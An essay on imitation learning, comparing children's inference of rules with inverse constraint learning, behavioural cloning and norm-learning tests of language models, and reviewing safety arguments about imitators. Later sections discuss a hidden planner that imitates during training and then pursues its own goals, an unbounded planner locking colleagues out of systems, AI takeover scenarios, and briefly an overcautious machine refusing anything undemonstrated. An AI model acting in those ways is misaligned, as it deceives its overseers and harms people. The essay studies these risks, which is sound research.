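Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a book with only two rules for mice. Some read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and others that mice must not visit them. All of them then rated whether a mouse was permitted to visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.9 after the two permissions and 5.7 after the two prohibitions. Both answers make sense if whoever wrote the book knew all the rules and wrote no more than necessary.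 Someone who wanted mice to roam freely would have no reason to list two barns they may enter.

Children aged four to six heard a simpler version. After hearing two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said Marky could go into the green barn. After hearing two permissions, 23 of 34 said he could not, though this result might be due to chance. A third group heard that mice *have to* go into the red and yellow barns, and 23 of 33 said it was not okay to go into the green one. Adults who read the same two obligations leaned towards saying he could, and fairly clearly judged that it was not forbidden.

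This is the best evidence that children can infer prohibitions from prescriptions. A child who hears "have to" as "may only" would think each required step rules out everything else. The three-year-olds who objected when Max the puppet moved a snail shell in a different way may have been making a similar inference. But Stegall and colleagues gave the rules in words, so it is a stretch to apply the result to silent demonstrations, and they had tested only 103 of the 120 children they planned. The inferred ban is also indiscriminate, since it rules out the green barn only because nobody mentioned it. A machine that refused to do anything its demonstrators had not done would be safe in one sense but useless for new tasks.

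Teaching makes an omission more informative, because a child can expect a teacher who knows a toy to show everything important about it. *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) describes a 2011 experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues in which children whose teacher showed them only one of a toy's functions explored the toy less and discovered fewer of the others. Similarly, no child tried a shorter sequence on Buchsbaum's musical toy after a teacher had demonstrated a longer one.

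The children with Bonawitz's toy seem to have inferred from the omission that there was nothing more to find, which was false. They could instead have inferred that they weren't allowed to look, and counting how many functions they discovered would not distinguish the two. Such inferences also depend on the demonstrator choosing what to show with the learner in mind. Most recordings of people at work don't meet this condition, because the people in them are just doing their jobs.

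Children don't have to infer prohibitions only from what they never see people do, because adults also tell them off. Partington and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of conversations between parents and young children, which found that parents rarely explain moral rules, and that when they do teach them, they typically use injunctions like "no!" and "don't!". Parents usually say these when the child has done the forbidden thing or is about to, so she learns both that a rule exists and which action it forbids. A recording of good behaviour includes neither the violation nor the reaction to it.

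### Inferring forbidden options from data

Inverse constraint learning is the machine version of the route example. It works out which options demonstrators treat as forbidden from the useful options they never take. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a model of the task that covers the possible situations, the actions available in each and where they lead, and the reward for each way of getting from start to finish. They call each such path a trajectory, written ξ, with reward R(ξ). Demonstrators tend to choose trajectories with a high reward, but not always the best one:

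P(ξ) = e^(R(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(R(ξ)) over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a set of options C removes some trajectories from that sum and leaves a smaller total, Z(C). The probability of N independent demonstrations D is then

P(D | C) = e^(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

as long as no demonstration breaks C. If one does, the probability is 0. The rewards in the numerator are the same whatever C is, so the way to make the demonstrations as probable as possible is to make Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding anything a demonstrator did. In other words, the method forbids the options that demonstrators should have found most attractive but never took.

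When the four routes are equally good, forbidding the fourth cuts Z from four equal terms to three. The probability of each observed trip rises from 1/4 to 1/3, the same factor of 4/3 as before, so 20 trips together become about 315 times more probable. Forbidding a very slow route hardly changes Z, because that route contributed little to it.

Taken to its limit, this method would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated, since each extra ban makes Z(C) a little smaller. The children who kept Marky out of the green barn made a similar leap. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by adding one ban at a time:

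1. For each single situation, action or feature of the task, calculate what share of trajectories would include it if there were no constraints.
2. Rule out any candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Recalculate and repeat, stopping when another ban would barely improve the match between the predicted and the demonstrated behaviour.

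The stopping rule matters because the method doesn't treat new constraints as unlikely in advance. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on the method, explicitly assumes that every set of constraints is equally likely beforehand. If the learner in the route example started by giving a ban on the fourth route a 50% chance, ten trips would raise her estimate to 95%, compared with 15% if she started at 1%.

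Scobee and Sastry first tried the method on simulated agents crossing a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. With 100 demonstrations, it found most of the real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right along the bottom of the grid has no reason to make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was not evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the predictions could match the demonstrations closely, but only because the method had added bans that did not exist.

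They then tested the method on the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor, but missed some of the squares it covered and marked three clear squares as blocked.

The walking experiment also shows that the method needs an estimate of what people want before it can infer what is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry got this estimate from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The obstacle then showed up as a departure from what the estimate predicted. Researchers rarely have such a baseline for human restraint, because hardly anybody has recordings of the same people doing the same work without rules against lying or stealing. They have to guess what people would otherwise have wanted, and a wrong guess can make a preference look like a prohibition. For example, a researcher who assumes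 that drivers care only about speed will conclude that a faster route past the sewage works is forbidden, when drivers are only avoiding the smell.

The method also doesn't separate what people may not do from what they cannot do, since the two look alike in the recordings. Scobee and Sastry define constraints to include both, and give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates hard because its engine is weak. A machine copying that driver should keep to the speed limit whatever engine it has, but it has no reason to accelerate gently if its own engine is stronger.

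The original method makes two other assumptions that are easier to relax. It needs demonstrations with no violations, and Scobee and Sastry leave rules that people occasionally break to future work. It also handles only tasks in which each action has a predictable result. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to uncertain results while also estimating the demonstrators' tolerance for risk. That estimate could help distinguish people who avoid a dangerous option out of caution from people who have a rule against it.

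### Watching a community

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put learners among several agents that share the same norms, so each learner has more to watch than it would with a single demonstrator. Their agents collect apples in a simulated world with marked territories and a river that needs cleaning. In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. Two were prohibitions, such as one against taking apples from another agent's territory, and three were obligations, such as cleaning the river when more than 30% of it was dirty.

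The newcomer considered 68 possible norms. It assumed that the other agents knew the norms and otherwise pursued their own rewards, so when one passed up apples it could easily have collected, the newcomer could treat that as evidence of a prohibition. Agents did not punish one another. At each step, the newcomer used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each norm separately.

By the end, the newcomer was at least 95% confident in 83% of the norms that the others really followed. But only 32% of the norms it was that confident about were real. A quarter of the way through, the figure was 47%, though the newcomer had found only a quarter of the real norms by then. Some of the errors were harmless near-duplicates of real norms, such as the cleaning rule with a different threshold for dirt. Others came from assuming that something was forbidden because nobody did it. For example, the newcomer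 sometimes concluded that agents may not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody had moved in those conditions because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such mistaken rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions", and they are like the closed road in the route example.

Another of their experiments suggests that prohibitions aren't always harder to learn. They gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew no norms. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived across generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tied to a role, such as cleaning the river, faded, and even a lifespan of 600 steps didn't reliably preserve them.

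The main reason is probably that learners saw the apple norm at work more often than the cleaning norm. All six agents had to leave the apples alone, and each gave evidence of this whenever it passed some by. Only two agents were cleaners, and they had to clean only when the river was dirty. The simulation may also have made obligations fragile, because every ten steps each agent redrew the set of norms it followed, and it often dropped a long job halfway through. Still, the result fits the arithmetic, because when everyone always wants something and the learner knows it, seeing them leave it alone quickly becomes strong evidence of a prohibition. These agents had the advantage of knowing exactly how much everyone wanted apples.

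A prohibition that agents wrongly infer can also become a real norm. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started three agents with no norms, the agents still came to share some, many of them silly rules that did nothing useful. An agent that wrongly suspects a ban may obey it as a precaution, and other agents may then take its behavior as evidence that the ban exists.

Experiments with language models suggest that they make much less use of what other agents don't do. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a newcomer in a simulated setting, such as a café or shop, for 200 steps. The community there enforced a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or how to queue, and a red cross appeared for one step over any agent that broke it. The newcomer kept a written account of what it thought the norm was, and another language model judged whether it was right. These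 accounts improved most after the newcomers' own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had inferred a rule that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another social group. It kept this rule after seeing other agents break it 173 times without a red cross, and revised it only when one of its own moves got a cross. Those 173 moves were much easier to learn from than a gap in the demonstrations, because repeatedly seeing people do something without any reaction is direct evidence that it is allowed.

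The models' limited memory may explain part of this. Each had access to its last ten steps and a permanent list of the violations it had seen, so it kept a record of violations but lost most of the harmless moves. Even so, agents within those ten steps were often doing the supposedly forbidden thing. People who took the same test said they relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on watching and on their own mistakes. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it finished its task without a violation in about 91% of test runs, up from 44%, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was.

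## What behavioural cloning copies

Inverse constraint learning at least searches for the rules behind people's behaviour. Behavioural cloning does not. It adjusts a policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of log π(a | x)

Here x is a recorded situation, a is the action the demonstrator took in it, and π(a | x) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The average covers every recorded step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the same formula underlies the training of language models, where a is the next token.

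The logarithm heavily penalises actions to which the policy gave a low probability. An action given 50% contributes −0.69 to the average, and one given 1% contributes −4.6. If a demonstrator takes an action to which the policy gave zero probability, the average drops to minus infinity.

Suppose that a hundred adults open the sticker box and thirty of them tap it first. A policy that taps with probability q then scores 0.3 × log q + 0.7 × log(1 − q):

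| How often the policy taps | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | minus infinity |
| 10% | −0.76 |
| 30% | −0.61 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
| Always | minus infinity |

The score is highest at exactly 30%, so a perfect clone taps on 30% of its turns. A policy that always opened the door straight away would earn a sticker every time but get the worst possible score, because the formula has no term for stickers.

The cloning objective has no term for reasons either. If ten of the thirty adults tap because they think it is the rule, ten tap out of habit and ten knock the box with a sleeve, the best policy is the same as if all thirty were following a rule. Three-year-olds responded differently to a deliberate act and an accident that looked just like it. A clone can do so only if something in the recordings distinguishes the two, such as an adult saying "Oops!" Written text often contains such cues, including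 people telling each other off, so a language model has more evidence to learn from than a network trained only on taps.

The formula also doesn't specify how the 30% is spread across people. Suppose thirty of the adults always tap and seventy never do. A policy that sees only the current box will tap at random on 30% of its turns, which none of the adults did. If it can also see its own earlier turns, it imitates them best by tapping the first box with 30% probability and then repeating that choice. Language models can see their earlier turns, because the text so far includes what they have written. A language model that imitated perfectly would therefore behave like one person picked at random from those it imitates, not like an average of them. If one writer in a hundred were a swindler, it would occasionally write like a swindler throughout a text.

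Nobody in the example shook the box, so the policy does best by giving shaking a probability of zero. But the training pressure weakens as the probability falls. Going from 0.1% to zero improves the score by only 0.001, and the networks people use for this usually cannot output exactly zero. So shaking becomes unlikely rather than forbidden. A clone with a 0.1% chance of shaking the box on each turn has a 63% chance of shaking it at least once in a thousand turns. The clone would also learn the same small probability whether the adults thought shaking was wrong or had never thought of it.

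### Braking because the brake light is on

A clone can score well on recorded situations without responding to the same things as its demonstrators. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, and the other is given images of the road only. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver who is braking usually goes on braking, so the first network can predict braking very well from the light, and it learns to brake only when the light is already on. On the road it never starts braking, while the second network drives well.

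To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the clones' input in several standard tasks. In Atari games, for example, they showed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. The clones with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone given the number predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but played worse.

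They also cite earlier work by a different team, which trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it. But when it drove, it got only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the number of collisions varied a lot.

Engineers usually check a model on examples they kept out of its training, but here that check was misleading. Those examples also came from the expert's driving, in which the light and the braking always occurred together. One occurred without the other only when the clone was driving.

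de Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which features the expert responds to. One way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. The other is to let the candidates act and see which earn the most reward. With n features there are 2^n possible sets of causes, so they train a single network that can stand in for all of them. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same example and treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. *GABRIL* (2025) tries to reduce causal confusion by using data on gaze, which makes sense if where drivers look is a clue to what they are reacting to.

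Lyons also explains overimitation by a causal mistake. In that explanation, the child wrongly thinks the tap helps to open the box's door, whereas the clone is wrong about the demonstrator, specifically about what made the driver brake.

Mistakes of this second sort could stop a clone from learning restraint. Suppose pharmacists refuse to hand over a drug without a prescription, type "refused" in the customer's notes, and keep refusing when the customer argues. A model given the notes could predict most of these refusals from the word "refused". A new customer's notes would be blank, so the model might hand over the drug.

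### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Pomerleau's network had few examples of a car at an odd angle, because its human driver rarely got into that position. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model's outputs do not affect which examples it sees next, but a clone's actions do. A small mistake can therefore take the clone somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes further mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the limit on how far a clone can fall behind its demonstrator grows with the square of the length of the task.

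The loss grows with roughly the square of the task's length because a longer task gives a clone more chances to go wrong and more steps to lose when it does. Suppose a clone goes wrong on one step in 10,000 and never gets back on track. On a task of 100 steps, it loses about half a step on average. On a task of 1,000 steps, it is about ten times as likely to go wrong and loses about ten times as many steps when it does, so its average loss is about 48 steps.

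Ross and Bagnell's solution was to train over several rounds, gradually replacing the expert's policy with the learned one. They tried it on a racing game and on Mario Bros. In later methods, the learner acts and the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. An adult does much the same when standing beside a child and correcting her. A recording cannot correct the learner, which for a long time seemed to be a basic weakness of learning from recordings.

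Foster and colleagues argue that the weakness is smaller than it seemed. The older analysis counts mistakes step by step and assumes that each one can ruin everything after it. They consider the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. Since a run can be ruined only once, the expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by the highest total reward a run can earn. They prove that the chance shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the run. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

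The proof assumes that training uses the log-probability formula and that the same parameters handle every step, as they do in most modern networks. It also assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If demonstrators vary, as the hundred adults did, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length in the worst case.

The clone must also be capable of matching the demonstrator exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by having one neural network copy another of the same design. Longer runs hardly affected the clone's performance at making a simulated figure walk or playing an Atari game. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, the clone did worse on longer sequences, apparently because the expert's policy got more complicated. We do not know whether any network can match a person exactly,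 and people react to things that recordings leave out. Foster and colleagues expect that cloning from recordings is often unstable in practice.

Their guarantee also covers only runs that begin the way the demonstrators' runs began. It does not apply when a user deliberately puts a model in a situation that no demonstrator faced, which is where restraint is most needed.

### The same purpose with a different object

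In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how far robots can depart from a demonstration and still do the job. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task and tries the same task in its own scene, which may differ from the one in the video. There are four levels of difference, which they illustrate with a person making tea from a tea bag.

They tested four models on real robots. The models had first trained on up to 45 other tasks, and then on ten demonstrations of each new one. People watched the results and judged whether the robot had succeeded:

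| The robot's scene | Average of all four models | Best model (XSkill) | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same objects in the same places | 42% | 53% | 38% |
| The tea bag is somewhere else | 42% | 57% | 36% |
| Loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag | 39% | 56% | 33% |
| Matcha powder, which has to be mixed and not steeped | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The robots coped about as well with a rearranged scene as with an identical one, and nearly as well with a different object of the same kind. They did worse when they had to achieve the same purpose with an object that works differently. Zhou and colleagues call this a collapse, which is fair for XSkill, but the other models started with lower success rates and declined only gradually. All the models did badly on new tasks without the ten demonstrations. In simulation, where Zhou and colleagues tested more models, none succeeded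 more than 13% of the time.

Better training might improve these results. Zhou and colleagues froze the parts of each model that process images and language to keep the comparison fair, and the models were not designed for this test. The children who found substitutes for missing tools in Yiu and colleagues' experiment did much better, but they only had to pick an object, not use it.

A robot that learns from a video of someone making tea with a tea bag, and then has to use matcha in a new kitchen, must work out which steps were there only because of the tea bag and which still apply. If the person in the video washes her hands and then steeps the tea bag, the robot should skip the steeping but still follow the rule of washing hands first. A policy that treats both as movements that come before serving tea has no basis for keeping one and dropping the other. The Imitator Game doesn't directly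 test whether a robot can make this distinction, because its tasks include no rules that a robot could keep or break.

### How a clone differs from a child

A child who watches an adult tap a box sees the adult's arm from the outside and has to work out how to move her own. Most behavioural clones don't have this problem. Pomerleau's network was trained on the steering itself, and a language model reads the same kind of tokens that it writes. The robots in the Imitator Game are in between, because they watch videos of people but also train on recordings of a robot doing the same tasks. For the real robots, Zhou and colleagues made these recordings while a person controlled the robot using virtual reality.

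The child also wants the sticker, and tapping delays her getting it, so psychologists have to explain why she taps anyway. A pure clone has no goal that tapping could interfere with, so its tapping needs no such explanation. Tapping would hinder the clone only if researchers gave it a goal, for example by rewarding it for getting stickers.

Children are selective about whom they copy. A clone copies its demonstrators in proportion to how often they appear in the recordings, so in effect the developer selects whom it copies by deciding what to include. Large language models can predict different kinds of writer differently, because the text so far may suggest a careful writer or a careless one, but this involves no judgement about who is worth copying.

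Finally, a child can correct other people. A steering network can't, because it can only steer. A language model can write "you have to tap it first", but its training text contains many such protests, so it may just be copying them. A three-year-old who objects to Max's way of moving a snail shell has probably never heard anyone object to that. A model's protest is good evidence that it has learned a rule only if the rule was new to it.

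### Imitating because you want to

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks imitation works in fundamentally different ways in people and in language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he describes pretraining as "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the next letter in a training text is "a", training directly makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context.

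Byrnes argues that nothing like this can happen in a person. Your brain learns to predict sights and sounds when you watch somebody, but to act it must send commands to your muscles, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. He says people copy each other because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it, and that this desire ultimately comes from rewards in the brain. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

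In his other example, a man called Ahmed is queuing for ice cream. By watching him, you learn that people can stand in this queue, that they get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. None of this gives you a reason to join the queue unless you already want ice cream. Most people also want to fit in, so when they see a queue they almost always have some feeling about whether joining it is the thing to do. Byrnes thinks this makes it hard to imagine a mind that learns all the facts about how people behave but feels no pull to behave that way.

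Byrnes made a related point in a discussion under a post called *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, which argues that an AI's upbringing matters more than its design. He asked what would happen if a model learned to predict a video feed of a loving family. When the mother says "How are", the model completes her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" But it would never say "I'm hungry" out of its own hunger. If its designers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, which doesn't help it predict what other people say. The post's author replied that designers could keep the model's own actions separate from its observations. Byrnes answered that they would then be putting in the motives that the argument was supposed to do without.

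The experiments with children support part of this. Five-year-olds copied more after watching a video about exclusion, and babies were more likely to copy people who spoke their language, so what children want affects how much they copy. The claim that all copying comes from wanting is harder to test. Some psychologists think that children copy new actions by default, without weighing reasons, and visitors to Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger who had already left. But Byrnes allows the motive to be unconscious, so he could say that these people wanted to copy too, and it is not clear what would count as evidence against the claim.

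If Byrnes is right, overimitation depends on a drive that pretraining neither uses nor needs, so findings about why children copy are little help in explaining why a language model does. This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't necessarily mean that language models will behave badly. Byrnes thinks that today's models mostly seem nice because they imitate people, and that they pick up humanlike desires and habits along with the behaviour. He adds that models may not generalize as people do, and that much of their training text is fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people behave. His main worry is about future systems that learn from rewards with little or no imitation, and that would learn only how to get ice cream from watching someone get it.

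### Whether a good enough imitator is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator's inner workings do not matter much if it imitates well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from a person. Training an imitator makes it harder to tell apart from a person, so a very good imitator would not do this.

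Much of their paper answers six arguments that an imitator could cause human extinction. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes over and pursues its own goals. One argument is that an imitator must contain something that can plan, because it has to predict people who make plans. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planning part might work out which emails and bank transfers would get a computer factory built, but nothing in the imitator would carry out that plan just because it existed.

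Another argument is that a network could contain a hidden planner that imitates people during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursues its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training the planner would only have to let the imitating part of the network run. A component that always answered "yes" could do that just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

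Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about human extinction and gives much less reason to expect ordinary restraint. People lie, steal and lose their tempers, and a perfect imitator would do these things as often as the people it imitated. It is also unclear how far humanity's record shows restraint, since one reason nobody has taken control of the world is that nobody was able to. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because an accurate imitator wouldn't do what the people it imitated couldn't do. But no person has ever run as ten thousand copies at once or read every email in a company overnight, so it is unclear what accurately imitating a person would mean for a system that can do these things.

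Cohen and Hutter also limit their claim to imitators. They think that agents trained to be as competent as possible at long-term planning are a serious danger, and that regulators should treat them differently from imitators. Most language models get reward training after learning to imitate, so the argument only partly applies to them.

David Krueger questioned the safety of imitation in a short post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). He argued that people's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate those decisions should also learn something like the planning process behind them. It probably won't learn the process exactly, and the difference could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn a version without the limit. Krueger was unsure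 how much this mattered. He noted that the mistakes could be fairly harmless, and that one could choose a type of model that is unlikely to plan.

Cohen and Hutter restate the objection as a claim that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a person would", so a model may learn that instead. They reply that the model has to fit all of its data, and that one that acted like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would be more complicated than one that always acted like a person. They also point out that no person has ever planned perfectly in this sense, which would include taking over the world as a precaution.

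I don't think this is quite what Krueger wrote, since he was worried about a near miss. Cohen and Hutter do discuss near misses, though they say this version should not be attributed to him. They answer that if a small change to a model would make it fit the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

Whether this works depends on the data. Suppose everyone in the recordings plans only until the end of the day, and all the benefits of their actions arrive by then. A model that plans until the end of the day and one that plans without limit would predict the same actions and get the same score. They would behave differently only when an action today, such as locking colleagues out of a computer system, would bring a gain next year. If the recordings include many people who passed up such opportunities, the unlimited planner predicts them badly, and Cohen and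 Hutter are right. If they include none, the two models score the same, and training does not favour the limited planner. As with the drivers who avoided the fourth route, a limit shows only when there is a real temptation to exceed it. A huge collection of human writing surely contains many temptations, but perhaps not those that only a very capable machine would face.

Cohen and Hutter's argument depends little on the child analogy. It requires that machines copy what people do, which is its fourth step, and that people behave tolerably well. It does not require a machine to see anything as a rule, object when others break one or want to fit in, so Byrnes's contrast does not weaken it. The argument would be just as strong if the experiments with children had all turned out differently.

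Copying selectively, as children sometimes do, would make things riskier. A learner that works out what the adult was trying to do, and drops whatever doesn't help, is close to the planner that Krueger worried about. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving robots something like this ability, because a robot that understood the purpose of a demonstration could cope with the matcha. But such a robot could also get the purpose slightly wrong and pursue it efficiently. An imitator that keeps tapping the box is less useful but also less risky in this respect.

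However, copying alone does not explain why a restraint would last under pressure. A pure clone faces no such pressure, but if a developer later rewards it for results, that training may raise the probability of an action that was only unlikely before. Whether the clone had learned the restraint as a rule could then make a difference.

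## Tests of norm learning in language models

In two 2026 papers, Gillian Hadfield's group tested whether language models can tell a rule from a habit when they see both at once. In each paper, a newcomer joins a group that enforces a rule nobody has told it about, and must work out the rule from what the others do and how they react. The models did this from the information in their input, not by training on recordings.

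### Why the rules are silly

A language model already knows from reading about cafés that customers don't take food from each other's plates, so testing it on that norm wouldn't show whether it can learn by watching. Both papers therefore use silly rules that a model can learn only from the group, like a rule that customers in a particular café must queue in a zigzag.

Wynn and colleagues cite Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield's *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) for the view that silly rules help keep a system of norms stable. They might do this by showing people that rules are enforced. In a village where people comment every day on what visitors wear on their heads, a visitor soon learns that the villagers enforce their rules, even if nobody steals anything while she is there. If the only rule were against theft, she would have much less evidence of this.

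Raphael Köster and colleagues reported a related result in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They found that pointless norms made simulated agents better at learning to follow and enforce norms. A plausible reason is that agents with more rules to enforce get more practice at enforcement.

### An earlier comparison with children

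In 2023, Yiu and colleagues compared children with language models on discovery, not on rules. They asked both to find substitutes for missing tools, and they described experiments with a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks were needed by trying things. Language models struggled to do the same when the researchers gave them the children's observations in words, such as which blocks were on the machine when it lit up.

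Yiu and colleagues also wondered whether large models would discard a demonstrator's mistakes, as children do.

The earlier tests used models of the GPT-3.5 generation, which read a summary of what someone else had tried. In the 2026 experiments, models act and observe the results themselves, and the best of them discover a hidden rule from experience about half the time. Researchers have also directly tested whether models copy selectively, at least when the choice is between a rule and a quirk.

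### A debate with a password

In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and the other two agents are copies of GPT-5 Nano, a small model from OpenAI. The three answer difficult multiple-choice exam questions, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Reading the others' reasoning raises the newcomer's score, but the other two share it only if the newcomer's last message followed the group's hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

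The 48 norms include putting a musical-note symbol in every message, writing exactly three paragraphs, opening with "Great question!", and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". The sanction is deliberately uninformative, because people often enforce norms through silence or exclusion without saying what somebody did wrong. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more over 50 questions.

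A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates hardly ever followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. But its instructions didn't mention a norm, and they told it to find constructive ways of restoring dialogue if the others were unwilling to engage. A person ignored by a group might well try being friendlier before she tries putting a musical note in her sentences.

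Wynn and colleagues therefore added a "normative module", a second language model that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

| Module | How it decides what to change |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match past conversations between the other agents |
| Infer + Edit | Writes a description of the norm from those conversations, then applies it |
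| Contrastive | Compares the others' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones, then writes and applies a rule |
| Theory of Mind | Also writes down what each agent seems to believe about the norm and whether it is enforcing it |

Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average. Modules that used Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Compliance was 61% for norms that required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only 17% for norms that required using a word an exact number of times.

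Some of the differences would be surprising if the model had learned a rule. When the norm was to begin messages with an invented word, Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 2% for "zorbax". Wynn and colleagues suggest that the modules may be tracking which patterns the model already produces fluently more than which behaviours the group enforces. Early luck could also explain some of the differences, because a module that produces the right behaviour once by chance benefits for the rest of the run.

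### Copying the quirks as well

Next, the two established agents acquired quirks that nobody enforced. If the norm was to include a smiley, for example, one agent might also write in lower case and the other use many exclamation marks. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied any of the quirks.

Newcomers that were better at following the norm also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which attend to sanctions, copied quirks somewhat less than the others but still copied them. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol. The Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and it gave them functions, such as using stars for secondary points in lists. In another run, the norm was to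 include a star, but the Contrastive module's description left out the star and required only the quirk "velmish".

The copying rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Direct Edit's instructions were to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, and those patterns include quirks. Direct Edit and Infer + Edit also used only conversations in which the agents used the norm correctly, so they had no rejected messages to learn from. Only the other two modules can provide evidence that models cannot use sanctions to identify a rule.

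Counting a message as copying if it contains any quirk also makes copying look more common than following the norm. A module that independently reproduced each feature of the others' messages half the time would follow the norm in 50% of its messages but copy at least one of three quirks in 87.5%. And a word like "side" can appear in an answer by chance.

Copying everything also makes sense when it takes little effort. A newcomer that can't tell whether the password is the lightning bolt or the star can include both and get in. Children do something similar when they copy everything at first and refine it later.

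The written descriptions are better evidence of a real mistake, because a module that was only hedging would have no reason to write that every response "must" contain a star. The Theory of Mind module's instructions told it to look for what was present in every message from the group, which should have ruled out a habit of only one agent. But the module received the others' messages pooled together without clear labels for who wrote them, whereas a person at the table would have seen that only one of the two ever said "velmish".

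The Theory of Mind module is a rough attempt to give a language model the kind of reasoning that Christian thinks underlies children's overimitation. Wynn and colleagues also tried a version that estimated what each agent thought about the newcomer. On six norms without quirks, this raised the rate of following the norm from 20.0% to 21.1%, an increase far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The model doing the reasoning was Qwen3 8B, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do.

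### Making the quirks expensive

If a newcomer copies quirks only because doing so is an easy precaution, it should stop when copying becomes burdensome. To test this, Wynn and colleagues capped the newcomer's responses at 200 words and told both the newcomer and the module about the cap. They also replaced the quirks with longer ones, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps before answering. At about eight words a line, the sonnet's fourteen lines would use more than half of the 200 words before the answer began.

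The newcomer's accuracy and its rate of following the norm both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best performer, these fell by more than 50%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying, and contrast them with the preschoolers who copied a useless step less when it destroyed something valuable.

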